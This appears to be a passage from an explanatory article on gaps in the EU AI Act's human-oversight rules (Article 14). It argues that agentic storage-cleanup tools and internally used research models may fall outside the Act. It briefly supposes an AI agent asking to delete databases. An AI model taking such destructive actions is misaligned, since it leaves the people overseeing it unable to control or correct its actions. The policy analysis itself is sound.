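Article 14 will not help many overseers, even after the delay. The stand-alone systems it will cover include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that cleans up a software company's storage would usually fall outside these categories, even if it asks to delete databases.

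The Act may also not cover the situation that most worries Dassanayake and colleagues. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An AI company might claim that exemption for a model that only its own researchers use. The claim would be harder to defend if the company also used the model to write its commercial software or later put the model on sale, but by then the people who are supposed to oversee the model could already have worked with it for months.
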